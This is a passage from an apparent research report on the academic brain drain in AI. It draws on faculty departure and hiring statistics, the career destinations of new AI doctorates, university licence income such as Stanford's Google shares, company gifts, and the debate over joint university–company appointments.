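Another problem with funding as a measure is that it reflects investors' opinions. In the first large funding round, AI companies whose founders had only bachelor's degrees raised $9.25 million on average, compared with $16.11 million for founders with doctorates and $19.78 million for professors. Investors may have been paying for knowledge, for the ability needed to finish a doctorate, or for impressive credentials.

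When they presented the 2019 results, Gofman and Jin suggested studying how professors' departures affect both research at their former universities and the jobs AI students get. Those outcomes, along with class sizes and the number of students each remaining professor supervises, would be more direct measures of whether hiring by companies weakens training.

The main estimates also come from a period when few professors were leaving. The last founders in the sample graduated in 2018, so the departures four to six years before graduation all took place by 2014. The estimates therefore exclude the 80 professors who left in 2017 and 2018. By Gofman and Jin's timing, those departures most affected students who graduated between 2021 and 2024.

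## Department statistics on teaching and doctoral supervision

Gofman and Jin wanted better measures of training than the number of start-ups, such as the number of students per professor. The closest source is the Taulbee Survey, in which North American computing departments that award doctorates have reported their own figures every year since 1974. It covers all of computing and doesn't count AI professors separately.

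The Computing Research Association (CRA) found that doctorates rose 14%, from 1,790 in 2023–24 to 2,048 in 2024–25, among the 98 departments that reported in both years. The published total fell from 2,352 in *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) to 2,198 in the next edition, but 153 departments supplied the first figure and only 109 the second. In a fixed group of 63 departments, CRA's *Doctoral Programs* shows computer science doctorates rising from 897 in 2020 to 1,351 in 2025, a record.

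### Professors hired and lost

Departments report why faculty left, but not their rank or what they worked on. The table covers everyone from lecturers to full professors.

| Reason for leaving | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | 93 (33%) | 105 (39%) |
| Took another academic post | 99 (36%) | 101 (38%) |
| Took a non-academic post | 34 (12%) | 20 (7.5%) |
| Switched to part time | 13 (5%) | 11 (4%) |
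| Died, other or unknown | 39 (14%) | 30 (11%) |
| Total | 278 | 267 |

The 20 people who took non-academic posts in 2025 came from 14 of the 109 departments that answered the question. Even if all 20 were tenured or tenure-track, they would be less than 0.6% of the roughly 3,600 such professors that departments reported. Professors in computing as a whole therefore seem to leave at a far lower rate than the one assumed in the staffing example in the section on economic theory.

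AI professors probably leave universities faster than their colleagues, but how much faster depends on who counts as an AI professor. The 40 AI professors who left in 2018 were about 1% of Gofman and Jin's sample. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted professors who publish at leading AI conferences and estimated that at least 900 in the United States could supervise doctoral research in AI. If most of the 40 belonged to that smaller group, it lost about 4% of its members that year.

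Unfilled posts are a bigger problem for departments than departures to companies. In 2025 departments tried to fill 477 tenured and tenure-track posts and filled 360 (75%). The most common reason posts of any kind stayed empty was that candidates had turned down the offer (46%), and only 21% of responses cited a failure to find a suitable person. CRA concludes that a shortage of candidates was not the main problem. But a shortage can also lead to declined offers, because good candidates receive several and turn most of them down. The survey didn't record where these candidates went, so some of the people who would have filled the 117 empty posts may have gone to companies and the rest to other universities.

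In CRA's fixed group of 89 departments, the number of tenured and tenure-track professors rose about 12% between 2020 and 2025. It fell about 5% in the last year, the first in that period when all three ranks shrank. That fall seems inconsistent with the hiring figures, because departments reported more tenure-track hires (360) than losses of every kind (267). Some of the new professors may not have started yet, or departments may have counted differently after CRA moved the survey to a new system. Companies hired at most 20 professors, far fewer than the fall of about 160.

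Departments expect to have 11.5% more assistant professors next year, but their forecasts are not reliable. In the 2024 survey they expected the tenure track to grow by about 7% in a year, and the next survey showed it shrinking.

### Students per professor

CSET calculated that computing departments went from 14 students per faculty member in 2011 to 29 in 2020, because enrolment tripled while the faculty grew by only 43%. Most of the new faculty were teaching staff, whose numbers also tripled. The tenure track grew by 27%, so the number of students per tenure-track professor rose by a factor of about 2.4.

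American computer science departments had about 41 undergraduate majors per tenure-track professor in 2024, according to Siek and Batten's figures. CSET's figure of 29 isn't comparable because it counts all students and all faculty. By 2025 the pressure had begun to ease, as total enrolment across bachelor's, master's and doctoral programmes fell by about 8%, mostly because master's enrolment fell by a quarter.

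Computer science doctoral enrolment rose by 25% between 2020 and 2025 in one fixed group of departments, twice as fast as the number of professors in another. The average professor therefore has roughly a tenth more doctoral students than in 2020. This modest increase could mean that professors are training more researchers or that each student gets less attention.

### Where new AI doctorates go

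The usual evidence for a brain drain is that most new AI PhDs now go into industry. This finding comes from Stanford's AI Index, which takes its numbers from the Taulbee Survey. The shares for 2011 and 2021 come from Stanford HAI, the university institute that publishes the index, and those for 2022 come from HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024). The newest figures and all the head counts below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

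| Year | To industry | To academia | Industry share | Academic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 65.4% | 28.2% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 70.7% | 20.0% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 62.7% | 31.6% |

The 2024 shares exactly match the Taulbee table, with 288 and 145 of the 459 graduates with known jobs in the United States or Canada. The 2011 shares differ from the newer head counts on which sector was ahead, but the gap was one person, so the two sectors were almost level.

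The 2026 report also states that industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022 and has since fallen to 65%. Those percentages leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work. By the earlier method, the share fell from 70.7% to 62.7%.

Academia's share of new AI doctorates fell for a decade, although the number it hired changed little overall. It hired 72 in 2010 and 79 in 2022, with a dip to 42 in between. Industry's number rose from 76 to 280 over the same period, so companies absorbed nearly all the growth in AI doctorates.

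Between 2022 and 2024, however, the number of graduates going to academia nearly doubled, while the number going to industry hardly changed. The 2026 report says that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. It is good evidence that graduates had not lost interest in universities, but only 38 of the 145 who went to academia took tenure-track posts in departments that award doctorates. Another 62 became postdocs, and big firms also recruit postdocs.

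The rise in academia's share may already be over. Across all of computing, the share of new PhDs going into academia climbed to 40% in 2024 and fell back to 33% in 2025, while the share going into industry rose from 55% to 61% between those two years. The newest figure for AI alone is from 2024, because the Computing Research Association has split up the table that gave jobs by research specialty.

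These shares differ from those in the career-record studies, which measured other people at other times. About 70% of the people who earned AI doctorates in North America in 2020 and went into industry, academia or government chose industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found only 53% of 2020 graduates in industry three years after graduation. The later date should have raised industry's share, since some postdocs leave for companies, so the lower figure must come from including other specialties and countries. Akcigit and colleagues' 68% covers everyone working in AI in 2019, not only new graduates.

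Departments also didn't know what kind of job 28% of the 2025 doctoral graduates from American universities had taken, and in 2024 they gave no specialty for 545 of the 2,352 graduates. If the graduates whose jobs are unknown are more likely than the others to be in companies or abroad, industry's true share is higher.

### Three explanations for the teaching shortage

CSET used data up to 2020 to study why computing departments had too few teachers. In a 2018 CRA survey, more than 90% of departments said they had too few faculty, and 62% had limited or planned to limit enrolment in popular courses. Swarthmore College held a lottery for places in computer science courses and cut the number of courses required for the major from nine to eight.

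CSET concluded that companies do poach professors, but that this is only a small part of the faculty shortage. If poaching were the main cause, industry's share of faculty departures should have risen as companies invested in AI, but it stayed between 11% and 18% a year from 2003 to 2020. CRA also recorded no clear rise in professors going part time, which joint appointments might have caused. In a 2020 survey of 105 departments, 32% had lost faculty to industry and 38% had hired someone from it.

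The newer surveys support this, since industry's share was 12% in 2024 and only 7.5% in 2025. Departments also hired 55 people from industry in 2025, far more than they lost to it. CRA's commentary says most of these people took posts off the tenure track, but about 25 seem to have become assistant professors, because the other sources in CRA's own figures account for only 89% of hires at that rank. Even if they did, newly hired assistant professors don't replace experienced supervisors.

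In the late 1990s, about five new computer science doctorates went into industry for every three who went into academia. By 2020 the ratio was more than three to one, though the number entering academia had stayed between about 170 and 260 a year since 2000. In a 2020 survey of 398 doctoral students in AI, 90% were interested in industry research jobs and 71% in university research jobs. A CSET survey of 254 AI doctorates found that 74% were likely to consider an academic career and 68% a job at a large company.

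CSET therefore rejected this explanation too. The surveys are weaker evidence than the job counts, because a student can be interested in both careers and still take the one that pays several times as much. But the steady number entering academia suggests that universities were offering about the same number of jobs.

CSET found the most support for the explanation that universities create too few posts. Since 2008, departments had filled 70–80% of tenure-track posts and 80–90% of teaching posts within a year. If candidates had become scarce, searches should have failed more often after about 2012, when companies began to invest heavily in AI. The 2025 figure for tenure-track posts, 75%, is still in the earlier range. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that AI and related fields made up 18% of the posts that universities advertised in 2019 and 26%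 of the people they hired, so AI specialists were not unusually hard to recruit.

Wills (2019) also reported that 56% of 147 institutions hired at least as many tenure-track computer scientists as they wanted. This figure can't be compared directly with CSET's much higher success rate, because a department that fills three of four posts counts as a failure in Wills's measure and as 75% in CSET's.

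A steady success rate doesn't prove that hiring was as easy as before. Departments may have lowered their standards or advertised only posts they could afford to fill. CSET points out that the rate also counts professors hired from other universities, who fill a post without adding to the total number of professors.

Company hiring and the shortage of university posts also overlap as explanations. Companies raise the pay of AI researchers, so a university with a fixed budget can afford fewer of them. It would then appear to be creating too few posts, although company hiring was part of the reason. CSET acknowledges that the causes are related, but its data can't separate them.

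Its conclusion is still convincing for undergraduate teaching. Companies hired too few professors to explain why the number of students per faculty member doubled, and universities can hire more lecturers if they find the money. But lecturers don't usually supervise doctoral students, so we can learn much less from it about whether research training has suffered.

### Funding cuts, visas and doctoral admissions

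New computer science doctoral enrolment fell by 15% in 2025 in the fixed group of departments. The timing and the other evidence suggest causes other than companies hiring supervisors or drawing students away.

Applications from abroad rose 88% between 2022 and 2025, and those from American residents rose 44%. Most students who started in autumn 2025 would have applied before that year's federal funding cuts, so the cuts could have changed how many places departments offered without affecting how many people applied.

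First-year graduate enrolment also fell in physics, although AI companies compete less for physicists. APS News' *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025* (2026) reports an American Institute of Physics survey confirming that funding uncertainty and visa problems contributed to the decline. As the first section described, AAU attributed the wider fall in doctoral admissions to funding.

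Visa rules seem to have hurt master's programmes more than doctoral ones. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of 2025 International Student Admissions* found that visa barriers were the most common reason foreign students gave for declining a place, and that acceptances fell among master's students but held steady or rose among doctoral students. Only 17% of the council's members replied to the survey, but the Taulbee figures are consistent with its findings. Among new computer science doctoral students whose background their departments knew, the foreign share rose slightly, from 71% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. If visas had been the main reason for the fall in doctoral enrolment, that share should have dropped. A lack of money is the likelier explanation, because a professor who loses a grant can't pay a student from any country.

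The National Education Association, a teachers' union, reports that financial stress has also forced many institutions to freeze hiring, cut tenure-track posts or rely more on temporary staff (NEA, 2026). It blames funding uncertainty and enrolment problems, and says that visa restrictions have disrupted the recruitment of foreign faculty.

Nationally, however, Higher Ed Dive reports that tenure-track faculty numbers across all subjects rose by 7% in 2025, the biggest rise since at least 2016, even as colleges cut other staff. If computing really lost 5% of its professors that year, something specific to the subject probably contributed. Companies may have played a part, mainly by hiring people who turned down university job offers. The drop in computer science enrolment may also have contributed, since departments with fewer students have a weaker case for new posts.

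### What the counts leave out

If a survey response lists one professor as having taken a non-academic post, that person could be a lecturer who went to a bank or the head of the university's largest AI group. The survey can also miss leaves and joint appointments if the university hasn't formally reduced the post. The 2025 survey closed in February 2026, so it can't include most of the moves that made news in 2026.

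The survey also does not measure how much time professors have for each student. In the 2018 CRA survey, departments reported heavier workloads and less time for research, but no later figure shows whether this has improved as enrolment has fallen.

The longest delay is between a professor's departure and its effect on the number of researchers. If a professor leaves in 2026, most of their current students will find other supervisors and graduate by about 2031, so the number of doctorates may not fall before then. A student who would have joined the group in 2027 would typically have graduated around 2033 and might have become a professor a few years later, after a postdoc. Because doctorates take years to complete, the record number awarded in 2025 reflects the large classes that departments admitted in the early 2020s, as CRA points out.

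## What universities receive: reputation, licence income and gifts

Universities lose teachers and supervisors when companies hire their researchers, but they may also share the credit for a famous researcher's work, earn money from inventions the researcher made before leaving, and receive gifts from the company. This money is usually small compared with what companies pay the researchers.

### Credit for famous researchers

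The Academic Ranking of World Universities, an influential ranking from Shanghai, bases 10% of a university's score on alumni who have won a Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal in mathematics. Another 20% depends on staff who won one while working there. The overall ranking does not count the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

The University of Toronto got the credit when Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Nobel Foundation listed him under Toronto, where he was an emeritus professor, although he had worked at Google for a decade until the previous year. The prize recognised in particular a type of neural network that he developed in the 1980s at Carnegie Mellon, before he moved to Toronto.

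CSRankings, a popular ranking of computer science departments, counts papers at leading conferences and credits all of a professor's papers, including old ones, to the professor's current university. When a professor gives up the post, the department loses credit for work the professor did there. This gives departments a reason to keep some tie with a star researcher, even one who hardly teaches.

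A researcher employed by both a university and a company normally lists both on a paper, so the university also shares the credit. By Klinger and colleagues' count, most company papers had a university co-author, so many universities have their names on work that used a company's compute. Some rankings divide the credit for such papers among the institutions.

It is less clear whether fame brings in students or money. In Gofman and Jin's data, universities that lost AI professors did not lose fellowship-winning students as a result, so a few famous professors may matter less to the best applicants than universities assume. Hinton's prizes also came during a worldwide AI boom, which would probably have increased applications and gifts at Toronto anyway.

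### The Vector Institute

Toronto's clearest gain from its reputation in AI was the Vector Institute, an AI research centre that opened there in March 2017, two years before Hinton's Turing Award was announced and seven years before his Nobel Prize. *Vector Institute aims to play key role in Canada's bid* (Henderson, 2017) describes it as a response by government, universities and industry to the departure of leading AI researchers from Canada. Hinton, who was then working for Google, became the institute's chief scientific adviser.

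*Vector aims to build an AI supercluster* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2017) lists pledges to the Vector Institute of C$50 million from Ontario, up to C$40 million from the federal government, and C$80 million over ten years from 31 companies. The institute gives a total of C$135 million over its first five years. The pledges roughly match this total, since half of the companies' money would arrive in that time, making about C$130 million. Governments therefore supplied around two-thirds of the money.

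Google pledged $5 million, less than a tenth of what it had paid for Hinton's start-up four years earlier. Taxpayers provided most of the money for rebuilding AI research in Toronto, so that money is better seen as part of the cost of losing researchers than as something companies gave in return.

The university also doesn't control this money. Vector is an independent non-profit that works with several universities, and it doesn't admit students or award degrees. Vector can still help the university recruit. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, left a faculty post in the United States for the University of Toronto and a senior role at Vector. In Toronto Global's *The Vector Effect*, Raffel attributes the move to the lower cost of supporting doctoral students and to federal programmes that match industry grants. This is one case, and Toronto Global promotes investment in the city,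 but Raffel's reasons have more to do with public funding than with anyone's fame.

### Who owns a university invention

Researchers at American universities normally sign over their inventions to the university. Before 1980 the federal government usually took ownership of anything invented with its research money. It had licensed fewer than 5% of its 28,000 patents, according to *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026). The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 let universities, small businesses and non-profit organisations keep such inventions and license them.

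*Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes how universities handle inventions from federally funded research. Once a researcher reports an invention, the university has two months to tell the agency that paid for the work. It then has up to two years to decide whether to keep ownership, or as little as one year if the invention is already public. If it keeps ownership, it must apply for a patent, usually within a year, and try to get the invention into use. The government can always use the invention without paying.

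From 2020 to 2024, universities and other recipients of federal money kept ownership of 56% of the inventions they reported and declined it for 21%. They were still deciding on most of the rest. Low commercial potential was the reason for 72% of the refusals.

By 2025 universities owned about 60% of the patents on federally funded inventions. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns to protect the Bayh-Dole Act, estimates that licensing of research by universities and non-profit organisations added as much as $577 billion to American economic output between 2021 and 2025, according to Palmer. The estimate relies on self-reported data and measures sales and activity across the economy, of which universities receive only a small part.

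### How much licences earn

A company can pay for a licence with a fee, with royalties (a share of its sales) or with equity (shares in the company). Start-ups have little cash, so universities often accept equity from them. Equity is worth nothing if the company fails and can be worth a great deal if it succeeds.

The main figures come from a yearly survey by AUTM, the association of university technology managers. Its *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026) counts 9,507 licences and options (rights to take a licence later) in the 2024 financial year, from institutions that spent $109.7 billion on research. They signed 10,277 in 2025, according to the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impact of the Bayh-Dole Act and Academic Technology Transfer* (2026). Agarwal's *From Lab to Marketplace* reports that they formed 1,095 start-ups that year, up from 941.

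Signing more deals doesn't always bring universities more money. In a 2025 presentation, the chair of AUTM's survey committee reported that licence income fell by about 24% in 2024. Royalties fell by 40%, mainly because Covid-related earnings were fading, while income from selling shares rose by 25%. AUTM doesn't sort licences by subject, so its survey can't show how much universities earn from AI.

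Income varies widely between universities. In 2025 Stanford earned over $88 million and MIT $60.9 million. The University of Utah's *The U remains a pathfinder for tech commercialization* reports that its $55.3 million ranked ninth in the country. The University of Iowa earned $1.63 million, according to its *Technology Transfer* (2026). Even Utah's income was only about 7% of its research spending, and MIT's was about 2.5%.

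A few inventions bring in most licence income. The *OTL overview* by Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing shows that Stanford earned about $1.7 billion from licences between 1970 and 2014. Of 10,000 inventions, 77 had earned more than $1 million each, and three had together earned $1.08 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total. Two of the three were in biotechnology, and the third was Google's search method.

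Iowa's researchers reported 95 inventions in 2025. At Stanford's rate of three big successes per 10,000 inventions, Iowa would have one about every 35 years. Katharine Ku, who ran Stanford's licensing office, said in Boston University's *Stanford expert on tech transfer tells Google's story at BU conference* that a university that sees 5 to 15 inventions a year is "just going to have to be really lucky".

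### Stanford and PageRank

Stanford owned Google's first important invention, PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin, devised it while he was a doctoral student. In 1996 the two took their software to the university's licensing office, which tried to sell it to internet companies.

Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. Stanford Magazine's *Starting Up* reports that several companies negotiated but none would pay the $1 million asking price, and that Novell, a software company, reportedly offered $500,000. According to the licensing office's own history, every company turned the method down. One company later asked for a non-exclusive licence, which would have let Stanford license the method to others too. The official in charge refused because such a licence would have hurt Page and Brin's plans for a start-up.

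Google took an exclusive licence in December 1998 and paid for it mainly in shares. RedOrbit's *Stanford Earns $336 Million Off Google Stock*, a 2005 newspaper report, gives the details:

| Date | Shares sold | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004, when Google first sold shares to the public | 184,207 | $15.7 million |
| Early 2005 | about 1.6 million | about $320 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | $336 million |

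By 2014 Stanford had earned about $340 million from the Google licence, only a few million of it from fees and royalties. If the university had accepted Novell's offer, it would have earned less than a five-hundredth of that total. Stanford's shares in many other start-ups had together earned $57 million by 2014, so Google is a poor guide to what a university can expect from equity.

### Why companies can hire instead of buying a licence

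A company needs a licence only for something the university owns, such as a patent or the copyright in software. If a search company had hired Page in 1997, it would still have needed Stanford's permission to use PageRank, but not to use what he knew about building search engines. It would also have owned whatever he invented next.

Much of what companies want from AI researchers belongs to no one, so universities can't license it. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing which experiments to distrust, leaves with the researcher. Anyone can use a published method that has no patent. AI researchers also publish quickly, and after publication the university may have only a year to decide whether to keep the invention. Google's engineers, for example, had the Toronto group's method working for photo search before Google owned it.

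Researchers also give away much of their code. A university can charge for software, and 141 of the 273 licences that Utah signed in 2025 were for copyrighted material such as programs and data. But when an AI group releases its code under an open-source licence, companies can usually use it for free. The university earns nothing from the code, but the group gains users and citations, and its researchers become better known to companies that might hire them.

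A university might try to recover more by claiming a larger share of what its researchers invent. Norway made a similar change in 2003. Until then, its professors had owned their inventions outright, a right known as the "professor's privilege". The reform gave universities the larger share, as in the United States. Hvide and Jones (2018) studied the change using records of Norwegian workers, companies and patents. They found that university researchers founded companies and patented inventions at about half the previous rate, and that the quality of the start-ups and patents also fell.

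Hvide and Jones think the most likely cause is that researchers lost much of the income from their inventions. They also argue that the researcher should get the larger share where the researcher's effort matters much more than the university's. This is probably true of much AI software, which depends heavily on skill and doesn't require a special laboratory. A university that claims a larger share may get fewer inventions or give its professors another reason to leave, though the study didn't measure moves to companies.

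Bayh–Dole mainly took rights from the government, not from professors, so the Norwegian result doesn't show that the law was a mistake. Norway's universities could also have gained financially even though there were fewer inventions, because they previously had no share in them.

### Gifts and research contracts

Companies also give universities money directly. In September 2015, a few months after hiring staff from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre, Uber gave the university $5.5 million. *Carnegie Mellon Receives $5.5M Gift from Uber for Professorship and Graduate Fellowships* (Walters, 2015) reports that the money was for one professorship and three graduate fellowships in robotics.

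If Carnegie Mellon invested the gift and spent 4.5% of it a year, as a typical university endowment does, it would have about $250,000 a year, enough for one professor or about six student stipends. The university expected the robotics centre's income over the next two years to be $23 million below its earlier average, a shortfall more than four times the gift. The comparison is rough, because the centre also had fewer people to pay. The Robot Report notes that the centre had $13 million in contracts without senior staff to oversee them, a problem that a new professorship and three students could not solve quickly.

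In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), OpenAI announced gifts totalling $50 million to 15 institutions, an average of $3.3 million each. The total includes research grants, money for compute and access to OpenAI's models, which probably costs the company less than its list price. The conditions seem fairly loose for at least one member, the University of Michigan, which can buy computing power from any provider and whose faculty receive the grants for AI research. Texas A&M, another member, has a project on generative AI literacy, which may also create future customers for OpenAI.

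Some companies support individual students. In late 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would give ten doctoral students up to $60,000 each, enough to pay a typical stipend for a year and a half. The winners also spend a summer as interns at Nvidia, so the fellowship is partly a way to recruit them. Companies also donate computing time. Google lends researchers its AI chips for free through a programme called TPU Research Cloud, and expects them to share their results publicly and tell Google how well the chips worked. The value of such help is hard to estimate, because lending chips that would otherwise be idle costs a company little, while a university might have to pay the full market rate for the same computing time.

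Under a research contract, unlike a gift, the company pays for particular work. Stanford's industry contracts brought in more than $97 million in 2025, according to Stanford University's *Technology & Inventions*, slightly more than its licences. That total covers every subject, including medicine.

Companies fund a small share of research at American universities. *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026) reports that universities spent $3.96 billion on computing research in the year to June 2024. Companies paid $188 million of this, or about 5%, while the federal government paid 66% and universities 22%. Across all subjects, companies paid 5.5% of university research costs in 2014 and 5.4% in 2024, so their share did not grow during the decade in which they were hiring many AI researchers. These figures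 leave out gifts for teaching and probably most free access to AI models.

The largest reported Meta offer works out at about $62 million a year. The $188 million that companies paid for computing research at all American universities combined would have covered three people at that rate for one year.

### Compared with the cost of a research group

Paying nine doctoral students stipends of $40,000 each takes about $360,000 a year. Tuition, benefits and the university's overheads can roughly double that, so a reasonable guess for the total is $700,000 a year, excluding the professor's salary and any large purchase of compute. The table shows how long each sum would support such a group.

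| Source of money | Amount | Time it would support a group |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa's licence income, 2025 | $1.63 million | 2 years |
| NextGenAI, average per institution | $3.3 million | 5 years |
| Uber's gift to Carnegie Mellon | $5.5 million | 8 years |
| Stanford's licence income, 2025 | $88 million | 125 years |
| Stanford's Google shares | $336 million | 480 years |

Company gifts are large enough to matter to one professor's group, and a very successful licence can support a whole department. But a company that hires from a university has no obligation to give it anything, and most of the money goes to universities that are already strong. A university that loses its only two AI professors is unlikely to own a patent as valuable as PageRank's or to attract a gift like Uber's.

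Replacing a professor costs more than supporting the students. A new professor usually needs money for equipment and for the first few students before winning any grants, and universities seldom publish how much they offer. Even with the money, a university may not find a replacement, since candidates often turn down job offers.

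## Leaves, joint appointments and other attempts to limit the loss

Professors are so hard to replace that many universities would rather share them with a company than lose them. They hold a professor's post open during a leave or agree to a joint appointment. Governments and donors have tried to make staying more attractive with research money and computing time. Few of these schemes were designed so that their effects could be measured, and most of the evidence is testimony from people who left, stayed or teach alongside those who left.

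### The dispute over joint appointments

In 2018 Facebook opened AI laboratories in Seattle and Pittsburgh, near two of the strongest computer science departments in the United States, and recruited professors who kept their university posts. LeCun, who had worked this way in New York since 2013, defended the practice in an article that summer, arguing that AI advances faster when people exchange ideas. Ben Recht and Alexei Efros of Berkeley and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois replied in a blog post, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*. They objected to professors giving 80% of their working time to a company and 20% to their university.

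In a lecture for a medal from the Industrial Research Institute, LeCun described having "half a foot in academia and one-and-a-half feet in industry", a split of roughly one quarter to three quarters.

The two sides differ mostly over what would happen if the university refused. Suppose a professor's full attention is worth 1 to the university, so an 80/20 split that gives the company 80% of the professor's time is worth 0.2. If the university refuses, the professor leaves altogether with probability p, and the university gets 1 − p on average. Agreeing is therefore better only if the professor would otherwise leave with a probability above 80%.

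The university may also be able to fill the empty post. If the replacement is worth half as much as the professor, refusing is worth (1 − p) + 0.5p, which is at least 0.5, and the university should refuse even when the professor is certain to leave. If nobody suitable will take the job, the threshold goes back to 0.8. The case for refusing is therefore stronger in a department that gets hundreds of applicants than in one whose candidates turn it down.

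The calculation leaves out two things in LeCun's favour. The company normally pays its share of the salary, so the university could spend the saving on another teacher. Students may also gain from a supervisor who works at a company. Yue (2023), a study of AI researchers with both university and company affiliations, describes how a company might affect their research. It can steer them towards applied problems that help the company but matter less to science. It can also provide data, engineers, money and technical problems that they would never have come across at a university.

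The only direct evidence on students is weak. Gofman found that their start-ups did worse after partial departures than after complete ones. Nobody has settled the dispute with data, and companies have since changed what they offer.

### Whether companies still allow joint appointments

The professors Sternlicht interviewed in 2025 disagreed about whether the number of joint appointments has fallen, but they were judging from what they saw around them, and none gave a count. Bari, who thinks joint appointments have declined, blames both companies' turn towards proprietary work and the millions they pay researchers to work for them full-time.

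The turn towards proprietary work seems at least as important as the money. In 2018 Facebook's laboratory published most of what it did, so a professor could work on a problem there and discuss it with students the next day. Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* cites a 2026 Stanford report noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the software they use to train their models. A professor who works on that software part of the week can't discuss it with students, who would lose some of the professor's time without gaining the knowledge that was supposed to make up for it.

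A joint appointment protects the university against changes at the company. LeCun kept his post at New York University throughout his twelve years at Meta and after he left. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Smith (2025), in an article on LeCun's plan to leave, reported that more than half the people who wrote the paper on Llama, Meta's best-known language model, had left the company within months of its publication.

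### The departures of 2026

Most of the professors whose moves to companies made news in 2026 went on leave. The table lists eight whose moves appear in Tiku's reporting, 张's account of The Information's investigation, or the philosophy blog post *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (Leiter Reports, 2026).

| Professor | Subject | University | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
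| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematics | Toronto | OpenAI | On leave |
| Chad Jones | Economics | Stanford | Anthropic | On leave |
| Anton Korinek | Economics | Virginia | Anthropic | On leave |
| Alexander Imas | Economics | Chicago | Google | On leave |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | Illinois | Anthropic | On leave, then left for good |
| Rahul Jain | AI | Southern California | Google DeepMind | On leave |
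| Sanmi Koyejo | Computer science | Stanford | Meta | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Computer science | Illinois | Meta | Unclear |

Reporters chose these names because they were prominent, so the table can't show what share of all departures are leaves. The nearest thing to a total is a rough count by The Atlantic, which found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

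That is a lot for four companies, when Gofman and Jin found only 211 departures to all companies and start-ups over fifteen years. But the 80 are everyone the magazine could find, whenever they left, so the number isn't a rate for 2026. It also can't be compared with the 900 or so American professors who could supervise doctorates in AI, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also hire physicists, mathematicians, economists and philosophers. Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply this year, but that is one professor's view from one university.

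Companies are recruiting from other subjects to meet their current needs. Tsimerman joined OpenAI's safety division. The economists will study how AI affects jobs, for readers in government and business. Levinstein works on the philosophy of AI and on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

Universities are hiring philosophers too. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, reports that the job market for humanities scholars may be bleaker than ever, except for the few who specialise in the philosophy of AI. Companies and universities want the same small group, and a university willing to create posts can at least compete for the younger people in it. Economics departments have more reason to worry, because the three who left were among the few economists who had made AI their main subject.

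### The reasons people give

Researchers mention compute most often. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and go back to working with graduate students on very limited equipment. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said that safety research on the most advanced models needed data, compute and a budget, according to 爱范儿.

Companies attract economists partly because they have data on what hundreds of millions of people ask their chatbots to do. University economists can see only the part that the companies release. Influence on policy is another attraction. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku about a friend on Capitol Hill who claimed that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. If that is true, an economist who wants to affect policy has a reason to join a company even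 at the same salary.

Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern, told Sternlicht that people with doctorates in company research jobs can earn five times a professor's average salary of $155,000, or about $775,000. When he and Google were trying to recruit the same promising researcher, Google arranged conversations with its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Birnbaum asked how universities were going to compete with that.

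People who have just taken a much better-paid job have an obvious incentive to say they moved for compute rather than pay. Curtis's survey of faculty around 1980, in which pay ranked third, is open to the same doubt. Compute is still a believable reason, because it explains things that pay doesn't. Hinton's group chose to join Google and stopped an auction while the price was still rising, and the companies with the most hardware became the main destination for young researchers after 2017.

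Some people turn the offers down. Luís Amaral, another Northwestern professor, thinks companies have oversold language models and worries about the damage to society and the environment. Bari, who says "many" companies have made offers, is working on AI modelled on the intelligence of birds and argues that universities are among the few places still exploring alternatives to today's dominant designs. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, says universities let researchers do long-term research without pressure for commercial results.

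Recent events at Google DeepMind support Soule. Two of its researchers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Financial Times, as relayed by 爱范儿, reports that the company reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the past year and that nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors have left Google. John Jumper, one of the two winners, went to Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs Google's AI work on science, replied that the science team had widened its scope without changing direction. A tenured professor could have kept working on proteins.

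### Whether people come back from leave

A good argument for leave is the cycle Gonzalez described, in which academics go to companies, learn how things work there and bring the knowledge back to their students. Companies now hold most of the tacit knowledge about training large models, so a returning professor could teach things that no paper contains. But Gonzalez expects most colleagues on leave at AI laboratories not to return.

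In the American payroll data, about 70% of those who moved to industry were still there five years later. The people who moved included many postdocs and others with no university job to go back to, so professors on leave may return more often.

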